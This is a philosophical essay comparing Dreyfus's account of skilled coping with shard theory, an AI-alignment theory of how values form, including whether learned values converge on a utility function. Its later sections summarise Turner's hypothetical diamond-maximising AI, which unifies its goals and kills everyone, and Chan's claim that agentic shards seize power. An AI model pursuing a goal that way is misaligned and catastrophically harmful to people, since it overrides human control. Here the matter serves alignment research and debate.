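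Merleau-Ponty's account explains how someone plays a good stroke better than it explains why she is on the court instead of visiting a friend. Dreyfus writes in a note that for Merleau-Ponty, the most basic motive of people and animals is to get a grip on the world, while for Heidegger, the need to be someone ultimately moves people, and they become anyone in particular only by acting. Since a torturer can have an excellent grip on his situation, a theory of value needs something like Heidegger's motive.

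### What replaces the rules

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages in how an adult learns a skill from an instructor. They acknowledged that children pick up many skills by imitation or trial and error.

A novice follows rules based on features that anyone can recognise without experience. A learner driver changes into second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour. A new chess player learns what each piece is worth and makes any exchange in which she captures more value than she loses. Dreyfus points out in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition* that such rules often fail. The car stalls on a hill, and the chess player takes a valuable piece that her opponent has sacrificed for a better position.

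The advanced beginner follows maxims, which make sense only to someone with a little experience. The driver shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing. No one can describe that sound precisely enough, so she has to hear examples. The chess player learns to attack a weakened king's side, although "weakened" has no exact definition.

Learners soon notice more than they can deal with. At the stage Dreyfus calls competence, they cope by choosing a plan, which determines what they can ignore. A driver leaving the motorway considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, decides he is going too fast, and then has to choose between easing off and braking. A chess player who has decided to attack the king stops worrying about pieces that play no part in the attack. Because they have no rule for choosing a plan, learners feel responsible for how it turns out. The driver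 is relieved if he gets round the bend and shaken if he starts to skid. Dreyfus thinks this involvement is essential to further progress, because good and bad experiences strengthen some responses and inhibit others. Learners who protect themselves by staying detached tend to stagnate.

A proficient driver no longer needs to choose a plan. Approaching a bend in the rain, he feels that he is going too fast, but he still has to decide what to do about it. A proficient chess player sees at once that she should attack and then calculates how. An expert sees both what to do and how to do it. The expert driver's foot lifts off the accelerator, and the grandmaster sees the move. Instead of relying on rules, experts distinguish between a very large number of situations, each with its own response. By one estimate, a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position.

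The Dreyfus brothers tested this on Julio Kaplan, an international master. They had him add numbers presented at about one per second while he played chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. He was only one player, and the adding may not have occupied every mental ability he uses to analyse a position, but his play would be hard to explain as the rapid application of consciously remembered rules.

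### Ethical expertise

The brothers extended the model to ethics in a 1990 essay, "What is Moral Maturity?", and again in the 1991 paper. They propose that if everyday ethical conduct is a skill, people should learn it much as they learn to drive. Their example, which they admit is greatly oversimplified, is a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks her where her friend is, and she tells him. After the friend's death she feels regret and guilt, and she adopts a new maxim, never to lie except when the truth might seriously hurt someone. This maxim also fails in some cases. With enough experience, she tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without appealing to either maxim.

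Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted this with the theory of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who placed people who decide by universal principles at the highest stage of moral development. In one test case, Kohlberg asked people whether a man called Heinz, who can't afford a drug that would save his wife's life, should steal it. Those who reached the top of his scale tended to say that he should, because the right to life is more basic than the right to property. Carol Gilligan, a critic of Kohlberg, described a girl called Amy who thought instead about how much the couple would go on needing each other, and looked for a solution that kept the druggist on good terms with them. Amy scored lower on Kohlberg's scale, but on the Dreyfus model she may be the more mature, because she stays involved in the particular case, whereas someone who reaches for a principle resembles a merely competent driver.

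Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that ethical experts do sometimes deliberate. An expert who feels torn between two responses looks for more information until one of them seems clearly right. Even when she feels sure, she may review how she came to see the situation this way, pay attention to what she had overlooked, and listen to people who disagree. Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrast this with the detached application of principles. They reserve that for situations so new that nobody has any intuition about them, and they expect it to produce crude results.

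The comparison with chess is weakest on what counts as success. A chess player wins or loses, but the brothers say that in ethics an expert does what recognised experts do and approve of. They admit this is circular but deny that the circle is vicious. A learner must also feel satisfaction and regret at the right things. Someone who enjoyed skidding might become a stunt driver but would never become an expert by ordinary motorists' standards.

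This standard seems too easy to meet. A society of slaveholders could train its children to feel regret at helping a runaway, and the best-trained would then count as its ethical experts. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept that people can criticise their own community's ethics in the name of justice, but say such criticism needs an independent justification, which their model isn't meant to provide. So the model describes how someone acquires her community's values, but doesn't settle whether those values are good.

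### McDowell's objection

The philosopher John McDowell accepted that skilled people usually act without deliberating, but he denied that their actions therefore involve no concepts. Dreyfus at first assumed that concepts must be general, like the weight of a hammer, but McDowell had in mind concepts that can be specific to a situation. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* gives the example of someone who sees a shade of colour she has no name for but can still remember and reason about. McDowell held that in mature human beings such capacities are always active, even in someone leaping to catch a Frisbee, and that people who act have some awareness that they are the ones acting.

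In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) admitted that he had misread McDowell but still disagreed with him. He argued that people exercise a capacity on particular occasions, and that it is a category mistake to infer that the capacity is operating the rest of the time. He also appealed to experience. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote that when he ran after a streetcar there was no "I" in his awareness, only the streetcar to catch. A grandmaster told Dreyfus that under extreme time pressure he sometimes found his arm making a move before he had taken in the position. Dreyfus accepted that people are aware of themselves while they learn, solve problems or respond to a coach. He thought this awareness disappears when they are fully absorbed, and returns if the brain detects that something is going wrong. He cited neuroscience models of skilled action in support, including one kind of reinforcement learning.

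Dreyfus's best argument is that if people were always implicitly monitoring what they do, paying attention to it shouldn't make them worse at it, yet it generally does. But the awareness McDowell describes need not be a kind of monitoring. Someone walking downstairs knows that she is doing so and could say so at once if asked, although she may stumble if she starts thinking about her feet. Dreyfus would say that she has the thought only once somebody asks. She can't easily settle this by describing her experience, because she has to interrupt her absorption to check. Sartre himself conceded that when he remembered the chase, he remembered himself in it.

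White reports Joseph Rouse's distinction between two senses of "conceptual", which clears up part of the dispute. Calling an action conceptual may mean that the person has concepts in mind as she acts. Dreyfus's descriptions count against that. It may also mean that we can properly assess the action by rational standards, which is compatible with everything he describes. Suppose a friend asks the woman who changed the subject whether she did it out of kindness or because she dislikes awkward conversations. The question is fair, and her answer can be right or wrong even if no reason crossed her mind at the time. Van Grunsven takes a similar view of practical wisdom, agreeing with Dreyfus that no set of rules can capture it, but not that it must therefore lie outside concepts altogether.

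McDowell seems to have the stronger argument for a theory of value, because people hold one another responsible for unreflective conduct, and praise or resent it. Dreyfus partly accounts for this by saying that a person takes responsibility for her absorbed actions because she can stop them. But she may be able to stop an action without being able to say what was good about it.

### Experts who think

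The philosopher Barbara Montero objects that Dreyfus has extended a plausible claim about everyday actions to trained experts, where it doesn't hold. As Bergamin (2017) summarises her view, true experts constantly monitor themselves and want to improve, which takes the explicit thinking that Dreyfus considers an obstacle. *What is skilled coping*, which is based on interviews with a professional string quartet, also provides evidence against a sharp division between coping and reflection. The players described states during expert playing that ranged from highly reflective to trance-like absorption.

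Some of the evidence favours Dreyfus. Performers under pressure sometimes "choke", failing at things they have done countless times, and Hutto and Sánchez-García (2015) note that experts are much more likely to do this than novices. One explanation is that pressure makes experts attend to movements they normally make automatically. In *Automaticity, control, and the perils of distraction*, Bermúdez examines choking alongside two other findings, that experts often can't remember what they did and that they sometimes explain it falsely. Bermúdez concludes that these findings count against one version of the view that higher-order mental processes guide skilled action, but support another.

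In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), Dreyfus calls self-monitoring invaluable for learning, coaching and solving problems, but he insists that anyone who monitors herself during a performance drops to the level of competence at best. This claim is hard to test, because if a violinist says she was thinking throughout a superb concert, Dreyfus can say that she would have played better without thinking, or that she has misremembered.

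Chess is a clearer test because masters do calculate. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) repeat Stuart Dreyfus's 1982 argument that calculation can't be crucial, since strong masters still play at expert level with only ten seconds a move. He added that chess is unusual because players can picture future positions completely, and that we shouldn't expect experts in other fields to look ahead in the same way. The second point is reasonable, but the first shows only that masters can play well with little calculation, not that calculation adds nothing when they have an hour.

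Most of this evidence is compatible with the part of Dreyfus's account that matters most for value. A violinist who is thinking about how to shape the next phrase isn't working out the pressure of her bow. Similarly, a man visiting a sick friend may deliberate about whether to mention the diagnosis, while his tone of voice and when he gets up to leave express his concern without his thinking about it. If he later listed everything he cared about that afternoon, he would probably leave most of this out.

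Dreyfus's tendency to treat fluency as the mark of the best action is harder to defend. White discusses a tennis player who has never learned a forehand and chops at every ball. Dreyfus was prepared to call her an expert so long as she kept responding intuitively with the best chop available. To learn a forehand, she would have to play slowly and self-consciously for months, and by Dreyfus's standard she would be getting worse. White suggests going back to Merleau-Ponty, who described people as moving between habit and deliberate acts, with each shaping the other. This also happens outside sport. A father may snap at his son fluently every evening. If he resolves to stop, his first attempts at patience will be awkward, and he will have to keep reminding himself what he is trying to do. Those attempts, made with a goal in mind, reveal at least as much about what he values as the snapping did.

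## Where do the two accounts agree, and where does the likeness stop?

Shard theorists and Dreyfus agree most closely about what experience does to a learner. Dreyfus holds that good and bad experiences strengthen some of a learner's responses and inhibit others, until she responds to differences between situations instead of following the rules she started with. The baby in Pope and Turner's example likewise learns to respond to a certain kind of situation without having a rule she could state.

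Dreyfus used neural networks to model how the past can affect a skilled person who isn't recalling it, because old cases shape a network's responses even though it can't retrieve them. He added that in a more brainlike network, the response would also depend on how active the inner units already were when the input arrived. He compared this prior activity to the expectations an expert brings to a situation. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard's context is very close to this, since they define it as the signals reaching the shard from the rest of the brain. On both accounts, a driver who has just passed an accident may respond differently to a bend she takes every day.

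Ten years earlier, Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, had discussed reinforcement learning with help from his brother Stuart, and wrote that it "fits well with the phenomena". People learn most skills by trial and error, with feedback from the world and no teacher. His example is a device that has to learn the shortest route across a city without a map. At each intersection *s* it keeps an estimate *V(s)* of the distance still to go. After driving a distance *c* to the next intersection *s'*, it corrects the estimate. A standard form of the correction is

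$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,c + V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where *α* is a small step size. Suppose the device expects to have 5 km left, drives 1 km, and reaches an intersection from which it expects 3 km. The journey now looks like 4 km, so the device lowers its first estimate slightly and becomes more likely to turn that way again. After many trips it drives the shortest route, though it has never represented the route as a whole.

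Dreyfus liked the estimates because experts can often tell how good a situation is without being able to say how they know. Shard theorists rely on a different part of reinforcement learning. They say that past reward shaped a person's shards, but that shards don't usually predict reward.

Dreyfus and the shard theorists also describe learning as moving in opposite directions. Dreyfus describes an adult with an instructor, who starts with rules and plans and outgrows them, while Pope and Turner describe a baby who starts with reflexes and learns to plan. Both descriptions could be right because they are about different learners, but they lead to different pictures of a mature person.

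| | Dreyfus | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| What experience changes | Which responses a situation draws from a person | Which thoughts and actions are likely in a situation |
| Things out of sight | Experience shapes how the present situation looks | A world model represents them |
| Settling on an action | The situation calls for it, and an expert feels no contest | Active shards bid for and against plans |
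| Where caring comes from | A learner must already care how things turn out | Inborn circuits release reward, and caring develops from that |

### Maps and competitions

Dreyfus concludes that the best representation of the world is the world itself, because experience changes how the world looks to a skilled person. That person encounters "solicitations", his word for the way a situation seems to call for a particular response. This account works well for juice on the table in front of a baby, but less well for juice behind her back, which can't solicit a response unless something in her keeps track of it. In shard theory, the baby's world model keeps track of the juice, and later lets her plan for things that are miles away or don't exist yet.

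Dreyfus could answer that she experiences the room as having juice in it, much as people see a house as having a back. That may describe her experience well, but it doesn't explain how she comes to have it. He also accepts that people deliberate when fluent action breaks down, but someone who takes the long way round a supermarket to avoid the sweets is acting on a prediction before anything has gone wrong. Shard theorists seem to explain better how people act on things that aren't present.

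The two accounts disagree less about competition than they seem to. Pope and Turner say that shards compete over plans, while Dreyfus writes that a proficient performer has little doubt about her aim, because it is obvious to her and not "the winner of a complex competition". But Dreyfus is contrasting her with the merely competent performer, who consciously weighs one plan against another. He isn't denying that groups of neurons compete. In Freeman's model, brain activity could settle into any of several patterns, but the tennis player feels drawn to only one.

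A shard theorist could say the same about bids. When one shard is much stronger than the rest, the person finds her goal obvious, and when two are nearly equal, she feels torn. Pope and Turner describe valuing a friendship as how one such influence on decisions feels to the person who has it, but they don't say how it feels when two influences are nearly equal.

Shard theorists explain behaviour from outside and phenomenologists describe experience from within, but the accounts can still conflict, because Dreyfus also makes claims about the brain. He uses Freeman's work to defend Merleau-Ponty at the neurological level, and argues that learning and skilled action need no brain representations that we could interpret as being about something. In the same article, he says that analysis and phenomenology are "each right in their own domain", but he means that Searle's definition of action fits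 deliberate action, while Dreyfus's own description fits absorbed action.

Pope and Turner do need such representations. In their account, the child comes to value juice rather than reward because her concept of juice took part in the decision that reward strengthened. If her brain contained nothing that stood for juice, this argument would fail. This is a factual disagreement that neuroscientists could in principle settle. Dreyfus might still be right about the child's first grab for the juice, since Pope and Turner treat it as little more than a reflex. That leaves open how much of adult life resembles grabbing the juice in front of you rather than turning round for it.

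They also disagree about where caring comes from. For Dreyfus, a person learns from success and failure only if she already cares how things turn out. Pope and Turner want to explain how people come to care about particular things, and they start from inborn circuits that release reward whether or not the baby cares. Their project is more ambitious, and Dreyfus had doubts about this kind of project in 1992. He pointed out that a programmer has to write a rule for the reward. In the city example, the rule can use distance, but human life has no such objective measure. A programmer would need a rule for how satisfying each action is in each possible situation, whereas people sense directly, through their needs, desires and emotions, whether they are acting appropriately. He suggested that these needs, desires and emotions depend in turn on having a biological body and growing up in a culture.

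Shard theorists can reply that no such complete rule is needed. Genes need to reward only a few simple things, such as sugar when a baby is hungry, and learning extends their influence to new situations. This answers the objection only if we know how learning carries over from old situations to new ones.

### Similar in what respect?

Shards are supposed to be most active in situations similar to past reinforcement events, when reward strengthened the thoughts and actions that led to it. Dreyfus's argument about similarity, which he directed at neural networks, is a serious challenge to this idea.

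Any two things are alike and different in countless ways. A juice pouch resembles other drinks, but it also resembles a cushion, because both are soft, and anything else that was on the table that morning, because it was there too. Once reward has strengthened grabbing the pouch, the baby will treat some new things as more of the same, but the reward doesn't determine which. If a network trained on pouches started reaching for cushions, its designer would say that it had failed to generalise. Dreyfus points out that we could equally say it had been using a different definition of the type all along.

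Dreyfus illustrates this with a story about an army project to train a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well, even on pictures it hadn't seen before, but failed completely when the researchers took a new set of photographs. The original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gives no source, and the story may be a legend, but it makes his point because shadows are as real a similarity between the pictures as tanks.

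A simple formula shows how much the word "similar" has to do. Suppose the strength of a bid in a new situation *s* is the sum of past rewards, each weighted by how similar the new situation is to the old one:

$$b(s) = \sum_i k(s, s_i)\, r_i$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward in past situation *s*ᵢ, and *k* measures similarity from 0 to 1. (Pope and Turner give no such formula, and a real brain would be far more complicated.) If we can choose *k* freely after seeing what someone did, we can explain almost any behaviour with the same history of rewards. In a trained network, *k* results from the network's design and everything the network has learned, so nobody chooses it. But then the design and the learning explain the behaviour, and calling situations "similar" only labels the result.

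Saying that only relevant similarities count doesn't help either. In another of Dreyfus's examples, a baseball manager replaces a batter with a substitute who has a lower average, and the substitute wins the game. The owner complains that the manager ignored the figures. The manager says the substitute bats better in day games, and this was a day game. The owner replies that he does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. They could go on indefinitely. To know which facts matter, you need to know what kind of situation you are in, and to know that, you need to recall the relevant past situations, which is the problem you started with.

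People generalise in roughly the same ways, so something must limit how they generalise. Dreyfus names three constraints, all of which come from having a human body.

1. **Brain structure.** Inborn features of the brain limit which responses are possible. Merleau-Ponty thought some perceptual constancies were in place from the start, as if people had already learned them.

2. **The order of experience.** What a learner meets first and most often affects how she generalises, and this depends on her body. Babies notice things within reach early and often, so the various ways of being reachable become an obvious source of similarity.

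3. **Satisfaction.** Situations and responses count as similar if they move the learner towards satisfaction.

Dreyfus thinks these three may be enough to explain why people acquire the same skills. He adds that people normally see a thing directly as a poor version of something familiar, and already sense what a better version would be, without comparing it to a stored memory.

Shard theorists can accept most of this. In their account, reward circuits play the part of satisfaction, and the order of experience already matters because children form concepts of real objects before they know anything about reward. Their assumption that the cortex starts out nearly random fits less easily with inborn constancies, although they suggest a few innate biases, such as paying attention to things with large eyes.

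Shard theorists can also draw on a resource that Dreyfus doesn't list, the idea that the brain learns mainly by predicting. A brain that groups things in order to predict them will group juice with other drinks before it groups juice with cushions. Credit assignment then strengthens decisions that use those groupings. This is a promising answer, but the child still has many useful groupings to choose from, and it leaves open which of them a given reward will attach to.

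### Obedience, drowning children and sunflowers

In the 1960s Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 went to the highest setting. Pope and Turner suggest that most people have shards for obedience and cooperation, because parents and teachers rewarded them for doing as they were told, and that an authority figure and an official-looking experiment make those shards unusually active. Pope and Turner don't claim they can predict the rate of obedience.

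The laboratory resembles a classroom, but because the man was crying out in pain, it also resembles the occasions when someone praised or thanked the volunteer for helping a person who was hurt. Suppose the volunteer has ten rewarded memories of each kind, and each reward counts as 1. If the laboratory is 0.8 similar to the classroom and 0.3 similar to the occasions for helping, the bids are 8 for continuing and 3 for stopping, so he continues. If we swap the similarities, he stops. If most volunteers had refused, a shard theorist could have cited the cries as the explanation with equal confidence.

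In variations of Milgram's experiment, only about a fifth of volunteers went up to the highest shock when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and 30 per cent did when they had to hold the victim's hand against a metal plate. Pope and Turner rightly count these results in their favour, since they expect what is present to have more influence than what is absent. But only the experiments showed how much each kind of closeness mattered, and many other theories fit the same results.

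Pope and Turner give a similar explanation for a case from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would ruin their shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, but few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner trace this difference to past rewards. People have usually helped children face to face, and perhaps an inborn circuit triggered reward when the child smiled. So a child they can see activates the relevant shard more strongly than a child they have only heard about. On this view, people learned to care about children one at a time, which is also why they don't give a hundred times as much to help a hundred times as many children.

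Most people have never rescued anyone from a pond, though. Pope and Turner's examples of past help are smiling at a child and helping one find her parents at a fair. To get from these examples to the pond, we have to assume that "a child in trouble" matters more to the similarity than "cold water" or "losing something expensive". Everyone will find this obvious, as Dreyfus would expect of people who share bodies and a way of life. The explanation relies on that shared sense of similarity but doesn't account for it. Their account of the contrast between near and far is more secure, because it assumes only that seeing a child is more like past occasions of helping than reading about one is.

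Pope and Turner anticipated the complaint that their theory could explain anything. They give the invented example that people become timid among tall sunflowers and are then easier to sell things to. Shard theory would have to explain this timidity by the reinforcement events that produced it. People may have pleasant memories of looking at sunflowers, but nothing in those memories would make them timid. So the theory gives no reason to expect a sunflower-timidity shard, and people don't have one.

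A reader objected that sunflowers also resemble other things, such as calm places in nature that are neither school nor work. Turner fairly asked how that history would produce timidity, but it is easy to find a history that better explains it. Tall sunflowers stand over an adult as grown-ups did in childhood, when deferring to taller people won approval. Pope and Turner's explanation of Milgram's experiment depends on this same history. The sunflower explanation is silly, but only because we already know that height in a plant doesn't work like height in a teacher. Pope and Turner could rule it out by appealing to how people actually generalise. Their reply is therefore sound but incomplete, since the theory does exclude some things once we know which similarities count, but it doesn't identify those similarities.

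John Watson and Rosalie Rayner made a loud noise whenever an eleven-month-old boy touched a white rat. He came to fear the rat, and then seemed distressed by a rabbit, a dog and a fur coat. His fear had generalised to furry things, though it could have generalised to the mattress he was sitting on instead. A study of one badly treated infant proves little, but it is an example of the kind of evidence shard theorists would need. A researcher would first have to measure which situations a person treats as alike, and then use those measurements to predict some other choice.

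### Can a network without a body learn human similarities?

Dreyfus thought that a network with no front or back, no preferred way of moving and no feelings about its failures would almost certainly miss the similarities that matter to people, and would look to us "hopelessly stupid". Earlier language models are a good test of this claim because they learned almost entirely from text.

On the whole they have proved him wrong. *Language writ large* notes that people often can't tell a model's output from a human's, even though the models have no sensorimotor grounding, which is a link between words and things through the senses and movement. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings of the similarity between colours, and between spoken consonants, produce maps much like those from human ratings. The consonants are the better test of what text alone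 can teach, because GPT-4 was also trained on images. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) extends the comparison to everyday objects, using more than 450,000 human judgements about which of three things is the odd one out. It finds that humanlike concepts can emerge from learning to predict text.

The likeness is weakest for the senses and bodily movement, as Dreyfus would expect. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered, for instance, how exciting a flower is and how far people experience it by smell or through movements of the torso. For each feature and model, the study tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than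 people agreed with one another. It found no sign of such a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on features such as emotion, but the same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily movement. Models trained on images did better on visual features. The models tested are now old, and a model may have learned more about smell than its ratings show.

The gap is also easier to close than Dreyfus supposed. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, GPT-4o-mini, further training on human ratings. They then compared how the model and people arranged English words by sensory and bodily features, and found that the correlation had risen from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, even though the test was in English, and training on the senses alone brought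 some improvement on bodily movement. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings led to much less improvement on the rating task. Dreyfus would probably have said that the human raters were supplying the intelligence, as he said about trainers in 1992.

He could also reply more broadly that people with bodies wrote the text. They mention cups with drinking and stairs with climbing because they drink and climb, so a model that learns from their words acquires similarities that their bodies first made important. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* similarly argues that the success of language models doesn't discredit embodiment, because the models learn from patterns of human use.

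This reply keeps Dreyfus's explanation of where the similarities humans recognise come from, but not his forecast, because a network can learn them without a body if it has enough evidence from creatures that have one. The results also give shard theorists some support, because they show how far prediction alone can go towards a humanlike way of grouping things. A baby, however, has no such collection of evidence and has to start with her own body and the people around her.

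### The question of influence

According to CHAI, Pope and Turner started from reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the theory behind their assumption that the brain learns by predicting. They refer readers to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes on learning in the cortex. They don't present their theory as a development of phenomenology or acknowledge Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty or Dreyfus as sources.

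Other people in AI alignment have questioned how much of the theory is new. Jan Kulveit thought most of it was at least approximately true, but complained that "almost none of the claims which are true are original". He traced the true claims mainly to work on predictive processing and to models of the mind as several agents. He thought the novel claims were mostly confused, including the claim that genes can't reach learned concepts. He also thought the new vocabulary made the existing research harder to find. Another reader compared the theory to the view of some behavioural economists that people construct their preferences when they have to choose. Turner accepted some overlap, but said shard theory was about which brain circuits produce such preferences.

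Kulveit's complaint is largely fair, but phenomenology isn't one of the sources he names. Shard theory is also unlikely to have absorbed Dreyfus's ideas indirectly through neural network research, since Dreyfus himself wrote that network researchers took their inspiration from neuroscience, not philosophy. He and his brother had described how experts respond to situations before they had a plausible mechanism for it. At one point they suggested that the brain might store holograms of past situations, and they were delighted to find later that network researchers had a better mechanism.

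Shard theorists therefore seem to have reached the shared claims independently. Their agreement is modest evidence for those claims, especially that experience leaves people with responses to situations rather than with rules, which the Dreyfus brothers concluded from watching drivers and chess players. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because Dreyfus and the shard theorists both took the mechanism from research on learning in brains and machines.

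## Does shard theory give up the utility function or only postpone it?

Shard theorists deny that anyone starts out with a utility function, but that leaves open whether people or machines could end up with one. In October 2022, Turner published a story about an AI that ends up with one.

Someone who rejects the maximising picture could mean at least three things.

1. People's present values are not a utility function, because no single ranking of outcomes guides them from one situation to the next.

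2. Agents that learn from reward need not turn into maximisers, however intelligent and reflective they become.

3. Maximising is not the ideal of rationality, so an agent without a utility function isn't making a mistake just by lacking one.

Pope and Turner claim that people's present values are not a utility function, and their theory would fail if this were false. In their example, a shopper avoids the sweets aisle because he expects to choose differently once he is in it. Dreyfus and Taylor would recognise their claim, so on this point shard theorists concede the humanist critique.

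It is less clear that shard theory's proponents think learners can avoid becoming maximisers. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked Turner whether a mind made of shards would eventually turn into something like an expected-utility maximiser. Turner answered that many such minds would. He imagined someone who cares about both dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs at work. She gets less done and ends up with fewer of both, so by her own standards she would be better off with a way of deciding that didn't work against the things she values.

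Turner considered this a fairly mild concession. The agent adopts a utility function to serve what it already cares about, and it would reject one whose foreseeable results it disliked. It also wouldn't work out preferences for bizarre situations it never expects to meet. Dai replied that shards might pick a bad function by mistake, or that competition might force them to pick one before they were ready.

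Pope is more doubtful about goals in general. On AXRP in 2023, he said he didn't think any process could point an intelligent system at an arbitrary goal. But that could be true even if every reflective system ended up with some utility function. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* lists, among the theory's claims, that advanced AI may not converge on choosing actions for their outcomes, but warns that shard theorists hadn't yet said exactly what they meant by this.

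Turner doesn't deny that maximising is the ideal. His argument about the daydreamer relies on that ideal at least in part, since he treats her inconsistency as a loss by her own standards. A commenter in *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* gives another common reason to take maximisers seriously, which is that they may be close to stable when they reflect on themselves and can change how they work. The philosopher Peli Grietzer proposes an alternative to maximising, but Turner's argument doesn't depend on one. Taylor would object that someone who merely weighs her desires is shallow, even if she never contradicts herself.

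### How shards might merge

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher outside Pope and Turner's group, summarised shard theory in nine theses in December 2022. Five describe the mechanism of shards, bids and reward, and present it as a good model of human beings. According to the other four, an agent's eventual values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and little on its architecture, trainers can reliably shape those values by choosing what to reward and when, an agent's failure to adopt the goal its trainers rewarded need not matter, and "agentic shards will seize power".

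An agentic shard has a goal and pursues it strategically in every context. When the shopper's health shard steers him round the sweets aisle, his sweets shard misses a chance to act and also misses the reward that would have strengthened it. Chan offers a toy model in which each shard *i* has a score *z*ᵢ, and the agent follows that shard with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

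If the health and sweets shards both have a score of 0, each determines the choice half the time. If reward then raises the health shard's score to 3, the sweets shard determines the choice only about 5 per cent of the time, although its own score is still 0.

This argument doesn't guarantee that the person will approve of the winning value. An alcoholic, for example, can plan his whole week around drinking. Chan expected agents to become more coherent over time but was unsure whether one shard would take over or several would merge. He also pointed out that shard theorists had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding shards in a given agent.

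Turner's story is about an AI that makes diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid having to say what human values are, and he admitted making up many of the details. The trainers begin with a system that has already learned a lot about the world and can imitate people. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects, so that reward strengthens decisions that use the concept of a diamond. They then set it harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, with a diamond at the end of each.

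The trainers also offer the AI gambles. In one, it can have two diamonds for certain or a 50 per cent chance of five, and they reward it for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. So the trainers reward something close to maximising, and the story gives little reason to think that maximising would emerge without that reward.

Eventually the AI can predict how situations will affect its own shards, much as someone might foresee that she will eat the pretzels if she walks past them. By now it has shards for power, games, reward and human approval, and its diamond shard has parts that pull in different directions. One part sometimes makes it stop to look at diamonds nearby, so that it misses a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it fetched the 100 first, it could still come back and look at the others. Both parts would do at least as well, so neither has a reason to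 oppose a change that removes the conflict. After enough agreements of this kind, which Turner calls a "values handshake", the AI has one utility function that is active in every situation. (It has also killed everyone, which Turner allows because the exercise is only about whether it would go on wanting diamonds.)

A standard result in decision theory explains why such agreements lead towards a utility function. Let *u*₁(*π*) and *u*₂(*π*) be the expected amounts of what two shards care about if the agent follows policy *π*. Suppose the agent can also choose between policies at random. If no other policy would give one shard more without giving the other less, then *π* maximises

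$$w_1 u_1(\pi) + w_2 u_2(\pi)$$

for some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that are not negative and not both zero. This sum is itself an expected utility. An agent that has removed all such conflicts therefore behaves as if it had a utility function, whatever is going on inside it.

However, the result assumes that each shard cares about a quantity defined in every situation. A baby's reflex to grab the juice pouch in front of her has no such quantity. The result also does not specify the weights, and agents with different weights could want very different futures.

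### Which utility function?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the plan in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that an AI trained only on diamonds would never learn to think. Training it on tasks that required thinking would also reward goals that had little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world. Even its diamond-related goals might be about glittering things, or about being near diamonds rather than increasing their number.

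Soares's most serious objection is that we can't tell from the strength of people's feelings now which ones will survive reflection. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. On noticing this, they might decide to care more about people they can't see, or less about those they can. Similarly, a person may loudly enjoy mocking the other side and feel only faint unease about it, but either feeling could survive reflection.

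Turner replied in the comments that his curriculum did include tasks that require thinking, and that he expected the AI to acquire other goals in addition to diamonds. He argued that if the AI cares strongly about diamonds when it considers adopting a utility function, it will reject any function that would lead to no diamonds. Its shards could also divide up resources, with one kind of comet going to diamonds and another to staples. As for the mockery, he thought a shard survives only if it is active during reflection and the other active shards don't bid against it.

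This is a good answer if the diamond shard is strong at the moment of reflection, but Soares doubts that it would be. One commenter thought the final utility function would mostly reflect the few shards most closely tied to reflective thought, such as a shard for doing science or seeking power. The commenter felt an urge to eat ice cream when they saw it, but didn't expect to conclude on reflection that eating ice cream was valuable in itself. Another commenter suggested treating self-reflection as a context like any other, so that the outcome would depend on how much rewards for finding diamonds in mazes make the diamond shard active when the AI is thinking about itself. This is Dreyfus's problem of similarity again, and shard theorists have no general answer to it.

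Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made a related complaint in *ricraz's Shortform*. Pope and Turner had said that most shards are optimisers only in the sense that a thermostat is. Ngo thought shards were interesting because they can range gradually from simple habits to full agents. For example, care for particular people might develop into a utilitarian part of the mind that tries to maximise everyone's welfare. In his view, shard theorists were so keen to reject the maximiser that they ignored how rational agents emerge from shards.

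Turner replied that he had addressed the question in the diamond story and in his exchange with Dai. He had written little more because he had burned out on explaining the basics and wanted evidence first. He later found some in a network trained to solve mazes. His reply is fair but incomplete, because the shards in the diamond story are already sophisticated enough to come to an agreement, and Ngo was asking how they get to that point.

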